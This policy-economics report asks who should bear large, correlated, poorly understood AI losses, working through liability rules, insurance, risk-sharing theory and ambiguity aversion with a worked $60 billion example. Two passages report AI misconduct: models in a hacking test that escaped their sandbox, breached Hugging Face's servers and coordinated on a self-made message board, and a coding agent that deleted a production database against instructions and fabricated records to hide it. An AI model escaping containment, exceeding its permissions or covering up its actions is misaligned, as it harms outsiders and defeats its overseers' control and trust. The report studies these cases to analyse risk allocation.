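# Who should bear the unknown, non-diversifiable risks of advanced AI: developers, deployers or insurers

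## The parties, the risks and an example loss

When an AI system causes a loss, liability law decides whom the victim can sue and what the victim has to prove. Insurers take on part of the loss in return for a premium. Governments end up paying part of the losses that are too large for liable parties and insurers to cover. Together, these arrangements determine who bears the risk of AI. Allocating that risk is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models and nobody has a long record of how such models fail.

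### From the developer to the taxpayer

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains and releases a frontier AI model. A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own product, service or operations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the bank JP Morgan Chase and the law firm Orrick as examples of deployers of AI agents, which are systems that make plans and act on them with little or no human oversight. The paper puts firms that build products on someone else's model, such as the legal software company Harvey, in a separate category, but this report counts them as deployers too.

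A third party is anyone else whom the model harms, such as a deployer's customer or a stranger who has never dealt with either company. Insurers distinguish a company's liability to third parties from the company's own losses, such as a wiped database or a lost week of work, which they call first-party losses. The distinction matters for fairness because a deployer can refuse a model it distrusts or ask for a lower price, while a stranger can do neither. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) studies compensation for third parties only.

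Other parties may have to pay even though they never worked with the model. Shareholders lose the value of their shares if damages ruin the company, but victims can rarely claim the shareholders' other property. Insurers pay claims up to a limit stated in the policy, and they pass some of their own risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Some insurers are mutuals, owned by the firms they insure. Taxpayers pay last. A government may commit in advance to pay losses above a stated amount, which is called a backstop, or it may promise nothing and improvise a rescue afterwards.

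If no rule or contract moves a loss to someone else, the victim bears it. Under negligence, a company is liable only when its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, so the victim bears the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. Strict liability makes a company liable for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the company bears the residual risk if it has the money to pay. A law can also place all liability for a class of harm on one designated party, which lawyers call channelling. These choices affect how companies behave, because a company that expects someone else to bear the loss has less reason to take care. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

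### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to the models looking for answers to their test problems, and describes the episode as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

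Hugging Face had taken no part in the test but had to clean up after it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and working through a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and it put no figure on the damage. Its chief executive chose not to sue and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). That sum is a demand rather than a measured loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* links it to his disputed claim that this was the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI also had first-party costs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the computing used in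 its investigation at $4 million to $15 million.

Someone may be at fault for the breach even though nobody intended it. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a commentary by practising lawyers, points out that the main American anti-hacking statute requires intent, which no human at OpenAI had. It suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI chose to switch off safety filters and run the models in an environment that did not contain them. If a court agreed, the loss would not count as residual risk. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over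 Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, civil penalties, the surrender of profits and the return of money or property gained through unfair competition. These remedies do not include compensation for Hugging Face's clean-up, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The incident is good evidence that behaviour nobody intended can cost an outsider money, but poor evidence of how often this will happen with commercial products, since the models ran with reduced safeguards and no deployer was involved. One feature that does carry over to commercial products is that the agents failed together. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research institute METR that the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarised, and they shared discoveries on a message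 board they had made.

### Independent or common, known or unknown

Discussions of whether AI risk is insurable often conflate two questions. The first is whether losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one firm makes a loss at another no more likely, or common. A common risk affects many parties at once, so pooling them does not average it away, which is why economists also call it non-diversifiable. The second is whether anyone can put a well-founded probability on the loss. If nobody can, economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Tran applies Knight's term to AI on the ground that both the probability and the severity of its risks are indeterminate.

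An answer to one question settles nothing about the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Probability roughly known | Probability unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent losses** | A customer-service chatbot promises a refund that does not exist | A new coding agent deletes its user's database |
| **Common losses** | A popular model goes offline for a day | A hidden defect in a popular model harms the customers of thousands of firms |

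The refund is a real case. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A company that handles a million such conversations can count the errors and budget for them, and one airline's bad answer does not usually cause another's. (If both airlines use the same model, the independence is only approximate.)

Trout and colleagues also recount a real case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, wiped a production database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The damage such an agent can do depends largely on the permissions its user gave it, so the loss is mostly that user's own. The frequency of such losses is harder to estimate from past claims because agents are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four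 months, so last year's claims involved less capable agents.

Outages cause losses for many firms at once, and people can count the losses from at least the short ones. The losses spread widely because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite. A hidden defect would spread the same way. For example, an update might lead a model to misread a certain kind of payment instruction, so that every agent running on the model starts sending money to the wrong accounts. A fraudster's email can fool any human employee, but no single update can give employees across the economy the same fault on the same day.

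An insurer can cope with either difficulty alone. If losses hit many policyholders at once but their probability is known, it can calculate a fair premium and the capital it needs for a bad year, though that capital is expensive. If losses are independent but their probability is unknown, it can start with a cautious estimate and correct it as small claims come in. Neither approach works for the hidden defect. The insurer cannot rely on small claims to learn from, because the first claim may arrive together with all the others, and without a probability it cannot tell what premium would justify tying up the capital. Selling more policies makes the problem worse, because each one adds to the potential loss from the same event. Insurers call this build-up accumulation.

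### Losses that money cannot repair

All of this assumes that money can make good the harm. It largely can when an AI system misdirects funds or ruins a database, but it cannot make good a death, even though courts award damages that the family can use. Human extinction would leave no one to claim compensation or pay it, and Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure it. They add that covering risks correlated with extinction may help to control them, because a failure of control might first cause smaller losses that someone has to pay for. Such cover might encourage precautions, but it would not compensate anyone for extinction itself.

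Money could repair much of the damage from very large losses short of extinction, but it is hard to find someone who has enough. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above. For scale, they put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion and from the COVID-19 pandemic at $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which has little reason to understate what insurance can do but some reason to want a government backstop for losses above those it covers. The $50 billion threshold is therefore best read as an informed guess.

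### The worked case

The example loss is invented and falls slightly above that line. A defect in one developer's model harms third parties through 4,000 deployers at once, causing $15 million of harm through each deployer and $60 billion in total. The harm is financial, so money can repair it. The example leaves open whether reasonable care would have caught the defect, because the outcome under the liability rules depends on it.

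The developer has $20 billion of reachable assets (assets a court could take to pay victims) and an insurance policy with a limit of $300 million. Each deployer has $5 million of assets and a $1 million policy.

| | Assets | Insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 billion | $0.3 billion | $20.3 billion |
| 4,000 deployers together | $20 billion | $4 billion | $24 billion |
| All of them | $40 billion | $4.3 billion | $44.3 billion |

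No party in the table has enough assets to pay the damages it might owe, a position lawyers call judgment-proof. The developer could cover about a third of the full loss. A deployer could cover $6 million of the $15 million in losses that passed through it. Even if the courts took all of every company's assets and every insurer paid to its limit, victims or taxpayers would still bear $15.7 billion. Insurance would cover about 7% of the loss.

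Estimates of the chance that the defect will cause the loss in a given year run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and nobody has good grounds for choosing among them. The expected yearly loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is therefore between $6 million and $600 million. Divided equally among the deployers, that is between $1,500 and $150,000 a year each. For a firm with $5 million of assets, $1,500 is a minor expense, but $150,000 might be a reason not to use the model.

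Waiting for evidence would help very little. Ten years without a loss are about 90% likely if the true annual chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9% likely if it is 1 in 10,000, so a decade without a loss would barely help to distinguish the two. When a loss did occur, it would be $60 billion.

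## How common risks should be shared

### What pooling removes

An insurer that covers a single deployer is gambling on that firm's losses. If it covers thousands of deployers whose losses are independent, it can predict its total yearly claims closely, because lower-than-expected losses at some firms offset higher-than-expected losses at others. A short formula gives how much uncertainty this removes.

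Suppose that n firms face equal risks. The standard deviation s measures how far each firm's yearly loss typically strays from its average. The correlation r measures how closely any two firms' losses move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the firms' total loss is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per firm, and the square root of that is its standard deviation:

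s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

The term 1/n shrinks towards zero as more firms join, while the other term grows towards r. With 4,000 firms and no correlation, the result is about 0.016s, so pooling removes more than 98% of the uncertainty. With a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 0.317s, roughly the same as for ten firms with uncorrelated losses, and adding a million more firms would barely lower it.

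At the high estimate of the risk, each deployer in the worked case has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $15 million of harm. An insurer covering all of them would expect claims of $600 million a year, however correlated the losses are. But the money it needs for a bad year, defined here as one that is three standard deviations above the average, varies by billions of dollars depending on the correlation.

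| Correlation | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Money needed for the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.6 billion | $0.09 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1 | $0.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $18.5 billion |

The worked case belongs in the last row because the defect hits every deployer or none, so total claims are either zero or $60 billion. If the defect occurs, even $18.5 billion would pay less than a third of the claims. An insurer whose premiums exactly equalled expected claims would need to collect them for a hundred years to pay for one loss.

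Even a correlation of 0.1 can also leave an insurer exposed to a year in which every deployer fails. Suppose each deployer has about a 0.9% chance each year of failing independently and a 0.1% chance of failing together with all the others. The correlation between any two of them is then about 0.1. In an ordinary year the insurer pays about $540 million, but about once in a thousand years it pays more than nine times the $6.3 billion it set aside. If it estimated the correlation from ordinary years, it would find roughly zero.

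### Dividing what pooling leaves

Someone has to bear the common part of the risk. *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964) analyses a market in contracts that each pay out in only one state of the world, such as a year in which a particular defect causes a loss. People better able to bear losses in that state sell the contracts to people less able to. A complete set would be impractically large because it needs a contract for every possible state. If each of 4,000 deployers may or may not have a loss of its own, and a common defect may or may not occur, the number of possible states has more than 1,200 digits.

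*Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996) shows that far fewer contracts are enough. Households or firms of the same type can pool their individual risks through mutual insurance and use Arrow's contracts only for the collective states. By the paper's formula, 4,000 identical deployers would need two mutual policies, one for years with the defect and one for years without it, plus two of Arrow's contracts.

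Karl Borch, an economist who studied how insurers reinsure one another, worked out when a division of collective risk is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. In every state of the world, each party's marginal utility (the value it puts on one more dollar), multiplied by a fixed weight for that party, must be the same for all parties. Otherwise two parties could both gain by trading a dollar in that state for some money in another.

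The condition becomes a simple rule if each party i has exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−w/tᵢ), where w is its wealth and tᵢ is its risk tolerance in dollars. Roughly, tᵢ is the largest sum for which the party would accept a coin toss that either wins it that sum or loses it half as much. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Marginal utility is (1/tᵢ)e^(−w/tᵢ). Borch's condition sets this, multiplied by the weight kᵢ, equal to a number λ that is the same for every party but varies with the state.
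2. Taking logarithms gives wᵢ = −tᵢ ln λ + a constant. Adding up all the parties gives total wealth = −T ln λ + a constant, where T is the sum of their tolerances.
3. A loss of L lowers total wealth by L, so it lowers −ln λ by L/T. Party i's wealth therefore falls by (tᵢ/T) × L.

Each party bears a share of every common loss in proportion to its risk tolerance. The parties also agree in advance on fixed side payments, which work much like premiums. The shares don't depend on probabilities, and *Optimal Risk Exchanges* credits Borch with the general point that the form of the agreement depends on the parties' utilities, not on the probability distribution. This holds only if all parties use the same probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a risk with no loss record.

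Suppose three groups share the $60 billion loss, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. Suppose also that the developer's shareholders have a combined tolerance of $60 billion, insurers $30 billion and taxpayers $210 billion (these figures are invented). The shareholders should then bear 20% of the loss, or $12 billion, the insurers $6 billion and the taxpayers $42 billion. With exponential utility, a party with tolerance t would pay t × ln(1 − p + pe^(y/t)) a year to be rid of a chance p of losing y, so this division can be compared with others.

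| Who bears the $60 billion | Yearly cost, including the cost of risk | Excess over the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three, in proportion to tolerance | $663 million | $63 million |
| Taxpayers alone | $693 million | $93 million |
| All three, $20 billion each | $730 million | $130 million |
| Shareholders alone | $1,022 million | $422 million |
| Insurers alone | $1,858 million | $1,258 million |

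Giving the whole loss to the group with the greatest risk tolerance costs only slightly more than the ideal division, whereas giving it all to insurers nearly triples the total cost. Knowing roughly who can bear the loss is therefore much more useful than fine-tuning the shares.

Markets may not reach even a roughly ideal division of risk. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) found that participants who take the price of risk as given will not in general reach an optimal division, and concluded that they would have to negotiate.

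### Who can bear the most

Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) show that under certain conditions, including agreement about probabilities, a group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. A company's capacity to bear risk therefore depends largely on how many people share its losses and how much of their wealth is at stake.

Most deployers do badly on this test. A small firm's owner may have nearly all their wealth in the business, and an equal share of the loss in the worked example would ruin every deployer. A developer's diversified shareholders do much better. An investor with a thousandth of their pension in the developer would hardly notice if the shares became worthless, though founders and employees with most of their savings in the company would be badly hurt. Diversification also protects investors less in a common loss than in an ordinary bankruptcy, because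 they probably own shares in some of the deployers too.

Insurers have diversified shareholders of their own, so in theory they should be nearly as good at bearing the risk, but the market for natural catastrophe risk gives reason to doubt this. The economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani note that the price of transferring catastrophe risk seems high and that insurers do not spread it among themselves as Borch's result would suggest. *The market for catastrophe risk* reports that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, although protection against those events should be the most valuable under the theory of risk management. The paper examines eight explanations and finds restrictions on the supply of capital the most convincing.

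Insurance also costs money to run. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2026) cites evidence that contracts often carry loadings, the charges on top of expected claims, of 30% to 40%. In the example above, insurers' share of expected claims is $60 million a year, so loadings would add $18 million to $24 million. Involving insurers saves the other two groups only about $8 million. Part of the loading pays insurers for bearing risk, but even without that part, their share costs more than it saves. With these invented tolerances, insurers' capacity to bear a purely common loss is not enough reason to involve them, so there would have to be another.

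Victims can be good bearers of risk when there are many of them. If the $60 billion loss fell evenly on 100 million people, each would lose $600. If each had a risk tolerance of $1,400, their total tolerance would be $140 billion, more than that of the shareholders and insurers combined. In another paper on liability under scientific uncertainty, Franzoni concludes that negligence is particularly suited to systematic harms, such as design defects, when there are many victims. Under that rule, the loss stays spread among the victims if the company was careful.

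This argument fails if the harm is concentrated. If the same $60 billion loss fell on one million people, each would lose $60,000, and their combined risk tolerance would be $1.4 billion. A rule that left them uncompensated would put the loss on some of the people least able to bear it. The theory of risk tolerance also doesn't resolve the objection about fairness to strangers.

### Spreading the loss over taxpayers

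Taxpayers have the greatest combined tolerance for risk because there are so many of them. The standard argument for relying on that tolerance comes from Arrow and Lind's 1970 article, *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*. The article concludes that, under certain conditions, a government should evaluate a project by its expected return alone, without adjusting for risk as private investors do.

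The cost of bearing a risk falls faster than the size of the stake. To avoid the uncertainty of a small stake, a person would pay roughly the variance divided by twice their risk tolerance. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's stake, which quarters the variance. Twice as many people then each bear a quarter of the original cost per person, so the total cost of risk halves. As the number of taxpayers grows without limit, the total goes to zero.

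In the three-party example, the taxpayers' $210 billion could be the combined tolerance of 150 million people with $1,400 each. If they took the entire loss, each would pay $400, and the risk would cost them $93 million a year on top of the expected loss of $600 million. With ten times as many taxpayers, the $93 million would fall to about $9 million, but the expected loss would not change. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result comes from spreading one risk over many people, not from the government's ability to pool many projects. The result is therefore unusually relevant to a loss that pooling cannot reduce.

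Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions:

- The government takes all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes on the net result through taxes.
- Each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows.
- The project's returns are statistically independent of each person's disposable income.

A government would meet the requirement about costs if it compensated every victim in full. If it compensated only some, the others would still bear shares of the loss that are far from negligible. Adding taxpayers doesn't reduce each person's share when the loss grows in proportion to the population. If a defect costs every resident $400, a country with twice as many residents has twice the total loss, and the loss per resident is still $400.

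The hardest condition for a large AI loss to meet is independence from taxpayers' incomes. A defect that reaches customers through thousands of firms may also close some of those firms and stop work at others, so taxpayers would get the bill when their incomes were down. Magill (1984) shows in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that as the number of taxpayers grows, the part of the risk peculiar to the project still vanishes, but a premium remains that depends on the covariance between the project's return and taxpayers' incomes. In his example with exponential utility and normally distributed incomes, the premium is each taxpayer's risk aversion multiplied by that covariance, averaged across taxpayers.

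Suppose the defect also costs each taxpayer $700 in lost income. With a tolerance of $1,400, an extra dollar is then worth e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as in a normal year. The yearly cost of the $60 billion liability rises from $600 million to about $980 million, even when it is spread over infinitely many taxpayers. That figure excludes the lost income itself.

The link between AI losses and the state of the economy could conceivably help taxpayers. Magill shows that a project that pays out in bad times is worth more than its expected return, because it is a hedge. By the same logic, AI losses would burden taxpayers less than their expected value suggests if they came mostly in years when AI was making everyone richer. That might be true of modest losses, which probably grow with the use of AI, but it is hard to believe of a failure large enough to interrupt the work of thousands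 of companies.

Foldes and Rees point out that even when underlying incomes are independent of the loss, the taxes on income and spending that governments use to raise money can create a dependence between a person's disposable income and his share of the bill. They conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* argues that a misreading of the theorem contributed to the expansion of the public sector in several Western countries. In AI policy too, the theorem gives no reason to treat a loss as cheap simply because a government pays it. A company with millions of diversified shareholders can spread a loss in much the same way, up to the value of the company.

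### When very large losses are not rare enough

The calculations so far assume a loss of known size. Some risks have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. In an extreme case, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare. Pooling independent risks with tails this heavy does not narrow the spread of the average loss. With still heavier tails, pooling widens the spread, because each extra policy adds another chance of a loss far larger than all the others.

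Real losses have an upper limit, if only because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. With that limit, pooling works again once there are enough separate risks, but the first several may leave the insurer worse off. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, models a market in which insurers may refuse to offer catastrophe cover or join a reinsurance market, even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. Each insurer would gain if all of them joined and pooled their risks, but one that joins early takes on a few dangerous risks without enough others to diversify them. The paper calls this a nondiversification trap, shows that it can arise when loss distributions have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, and suggests that a central agency may be needed to coordinate insurers.

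Insurers' failure to join a pool together would explain only part of any shortage of AI catastrophe cover. An agency that got every insurer to join could help them pool many separate failures of unrelated systems. It could also spread the loss from a single defect in an AI model that everybody uses more thinly, but it could not diversify that risk. With so few AI providers, there may never be enough separate risks for the pool to work as the economic model requires.

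Heavy tails also make it hard to decide how much society should spend to avoid a catastrophe. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such tails appear whenever people have to learn the parameters of a risk from limited data. Someone who does not know how variable the outcomes are has to average over many possible levels of variability, including very high ones, which makes extreme outcomes likelier than any single moderate level would. If the value of an extra dollar also rises fast enough as people approach ruin, the expected harm from the tail becomes indefinitely large. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

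Exponential utility leads to the same clash. Each of the three losses below is ten times larger than the last and a hundred times less likely. Beside each is the amount that the three groups in the earlier example, sharing in proportion to their risk tolerance, would pay each year to avoid it.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Expected yearly loss | Yearly amount they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 1 in 100 | $600 million | $663 million |
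| $600 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $60 million | $192 million |
| $6 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $6 million | $1.9 trillion |

The last figure is absurd, because nobody would spend $1.9 trillion every year to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $6 trillion. A utility function that produces such a figure is a poor guide to losses of that size. The table illustrates a common complaint that the theorem's conclusion depends on assumptions about utility near ruin, where there is almost no evidence. Nordhaus (2010) accepts that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when the theorem applies, but stresses that the theorem applies only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. Weitzman had already responded to Nordhaus's objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009).

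Nordhaus's restriction seems right for financial losses, which cannot exceed what people own. Capping the loss makes the result finite but not reliable, since raising the cap from $600 billion to $6 trillion changes the result in the table ten-thousandfold. Someone setting the size of a compensation fund should therefore distrust any calculation whose result depends mostly on the largest imaginable loss. The theorem hardly matters for a developer's own decisions, because the developer cannot lose more than its assets.

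### Sharing the loss without discouraging care

Everything above treats the probability of the loss as fixed. If the developer can reduce that probability by testing the model longer or releasing it more slowly, spreading the loss over other people creates moral hazard.

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) describes an ideal in which injurers and victims are both insured against financial risk and injurers take proper precautions. Liability rules differ in how close they come to this ideal. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) found that negligence and strict liability both create incentives to take care but allocate risk differently. A developer takes care under strict liability to reduce the damages it expects to pay, and under negligence to avoid liability altogether. Insurance makes the difference in allocation matter less, because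 whichever party bears the residual risk can buy cover. However, insurance pays so little of the loss in the worked example that the choice of rule matters far more than it would for a car accident.

Insurance also affects developers' incentive to take care. An insurer that can observe their precautions can preserve this incentive by charging careless developers more. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, full cover removes the incentive.

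Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that when care is hidden, perfect risk sharing is generally out of reach. His model has a principal and a risk-averse agent who divide an outcome x that depends partly on luck and partly on the agent's unobserved effort a. If the agent receives s, the best available contract satisfies

G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ/f)

where G′ and U′ are the marginal utilities of the principal and the agent, and f is the probability of the outcome. Borch's condition is the special case in which the right-hand side is constant. The additional term is there for incentives. The ratio fₐ/f measures how much likelier the outcome becomes if the agent makes more effort, relative to how likely it already is. An accident that effort would have made less likely has a negative ratio, so the agent should bear more of it than risk sharing alone would justify.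 Holmstrom shows that μ is positive, which means that this departure is always worth making to some degree when effort is hidden, costly and effective.

The three-party example shows roughly how large the departure is. Suppose the developer could spend $100 million a year to halve the chance of the $60 billion loss, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This would reduce expected losses by $300 million a year, so it would be worthwhile for society. But if the developer's shareholders bore only the $12 billion justified by their risk tolerance, the developer would save just $60 million a year and would not spend the money. For the spending to be worthwhile to the developer on expected losses alone, it would have to bear at least a third of the loss, or $20 billion.

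Raising the developer's share to $20 billion and dividing the rest between insurers and taxpayers in proportion to their risk tolerance adds only about $4 million a year to the cost of risk. Total costs, including the precaution, fall from $663 million to $436 million. The incentive is worth far more in this example than dividing the risk perfectly. The same reasoning applies more generally, because moderate departures from the ideal shares add little cost, as the previous table showed, while halving the chance of a $60 billion loss is valuable. If care cannot change the probability of a loss, however, fₐ is zero and Borch's division is the right one. Disputes about who should bear the residual risk are therefore often about whether the developer could have reduced it.

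In Holmstrom's model, when precautions make accidents less likely, the optimal insurance policy has a deductible, an amount that the insured party pays before the insurer pays anything. Both sides can also benefit if the contract takes account of any further information about the agent's care, even if it is imperfect. For example, a developer could bear less than $20 billion after the loss if its independently checked test records indicated proper care, or more if they indicated neglect.

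## What changes when nobody knows the probability

Most of the calculations so far used a 1 in 100 chance of the $60 billion loss, but estimates in the worked case go as low as 1 in 10,000. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, and the rest are now called Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought people usually cannot measure these because the situation is too unusual to group with similar ones.

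Knight thought insurance could work under uncertainty. Lloyd's underwriters insured businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation with almost no data. Knight observed that premiums for even the most unusual policies covered the losses if the underwriters were competent and cautious, because errors on one venture offset errors on another. This requires many unrelated ventures, and an insurer's AI policies are related if most of them depend on the same three providers.

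### Profit and responsibility

Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. If everyone could measure the chances, firms would treat losses as a predictable expense and competition would push prices down to cost. Knight concluded that profit can arise only from unmeasurable uncertainty. An entrepreneur promises fixed payments to workers, lenders and landlords, then keeps what remains or covers the shortfall. Knight thought entrepreneurs as a class could lose money if they had more courage than ability.

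This account suggests an argument that developers should bear unknown losses because they keep the unpredictable gains and control the model. A developer keeps what remains after paying its staff, lenders and suppliers, so it gains when a model does better than anyone could have predicted. It also decides how long to test the model and when to release it. Knight held that responsibility and control belong together, since people will rarely guarantee the results of someone else's work without power to direct it. He also thought outsiders could not easily insure business judgement, because the decisive facts are inside the head of the person making the decision.

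Knight was explaining who earns profit, so applying his account to damages goes beyond his claim. The best reason to extend it is moral hazard, but limited liability weakens that reason. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn the developer an extra $300 million a year and create a 1 in 100 chance of the $60 billion loss. The expected loss is $600 million, so the release is bad for society. But the developer has only $20 billion to lose, so its own expected loss is $200 million and its expected gain from the release is $100 million.

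Limited liability moves losses beyond the owners' investment to the company's creditors. Knight reasoned that the company's poorer credit should offset what the owners gain from this. That may be right when the creditor is a bank, which can charge a higher interest rate. But the victims in the worked case become creditors only when the defect harms them, so they cannot charge for the risk beforehand. Knight also noted that only people with wealth or future earning power can really bear uncertainty for others.

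The argument has another weakness. Even if the developer were rich enough to pay, liability would encourage it to take care only to the extent that it believed in the danger. In Knight's account, the people who take on uncertainty are those most confident in their own judgement. A developer that puts the chance of the loss at 1 in 10,000 a year would regard a $20 billion liability as a cost of $2 million a year. The precaution in the last section costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the loss, so it would seem to save this developer only $1 million a year.

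### Ellsberg's urns

Many economists came to think that Knight's distinction made no difference to rational choice. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if they had a probability for every event, even without data. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described bets in which many reasonable people do not want to obey those axioms.

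EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes one of them. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and a correct bet on the colour of the next ball wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both cases, most people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Their choices imply that

P(red) > P(black)

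P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. No probability for black can explain both choices. People are choosing the bets whose odds they know, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that fits these choices. Instead of one probability, the decision maker has a set of them, C, and values an option f by

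V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over all p in C

They work out each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, keep only the lowest figure, and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. If utility equals the dollar payoff, a bet on red is worth $33.33, and a bet on black is worth nothing because the urn may contain no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 and a bet on "red or yellow" only $33.33, so the rule predicts both of the usual choices.

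The maxmin rule gives the worst probability in the set complete control. If one more expert suggests 1 in 10, and the insurer adds that figure to its set, its premium rises tenfold however little it trusts the expert. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision maker give each probability a weight μ(p):

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)])

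If φ is a straight line, only the weighted average of the probabilities matters, and the person behaves as Savage recommended. If φ bends downwards, the probabilities under which the option does badly count for more than their weights. As the bend becomes extreme, the person's choices approach those of maxmin.

Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that it can lead people to abandon their earlier plans or turn down free information. An insurer that did either would be making a mistake, and regulators would have less reason to design rules around its preferences.

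### The contract that nobody signs

Suppose a risk-neutral insurer that follows the maxmin rule considers covering the whole $60 billion for a year. It thinks the probability of a loss, p, could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With a premium of π, its expected profit is π − p × $60 billion. This is lowest when p is 1 in 100, so the insurer needs a premium of at least $600 million, before any charge for expenses or capital.

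The developer believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, so it values the expected loss at $6 million. Even with the $60 billion risk tolerance we assumed for its shareholders in the last section, it would pay only about $10 million. No premium suits both sides, so they don't sign a contract. A smaller policy wouldn't help, because the insurer wants a cent for each dollar of cover and the developer thinks that cover is worth about a hundredth of a cent.

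It would be easy to blame the insurer's ambiguity aversion, but the smooth model shows that this is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose the insurer gives equal weight to the highest and lowest estimates, and that φ(x) = −e^(−x/a), where a is its tolerance for ambiguity in dollars. Its lowest acceptable premium is then

π = a × ln(½e^($600 million/a) + ½e^($6 million/a))

| Insurer's tolerance for ambiguity | Lowest acceptable premium |
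|---|---|
| Unlimited | $303 million |
| $1 billion | $346 million |
| $300 million | $431 million |
| $100 million | $531 million |
| Close to zero | $600 million |

Removing all of the insurer's ambiguity aversion would halve the premium, but it would still be 50 times the developer's valuation. Because the parties mainly disagree about the probability, evidence that brought their estimates closer together would do more to make a sale possible than reducing insurers' ambiguity aversion. If the developer used the insurer's probability range and the maxmin rule, it would value the loss at $600 million or more, and a sale would be possible.

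### Dividing an ambiguous loss

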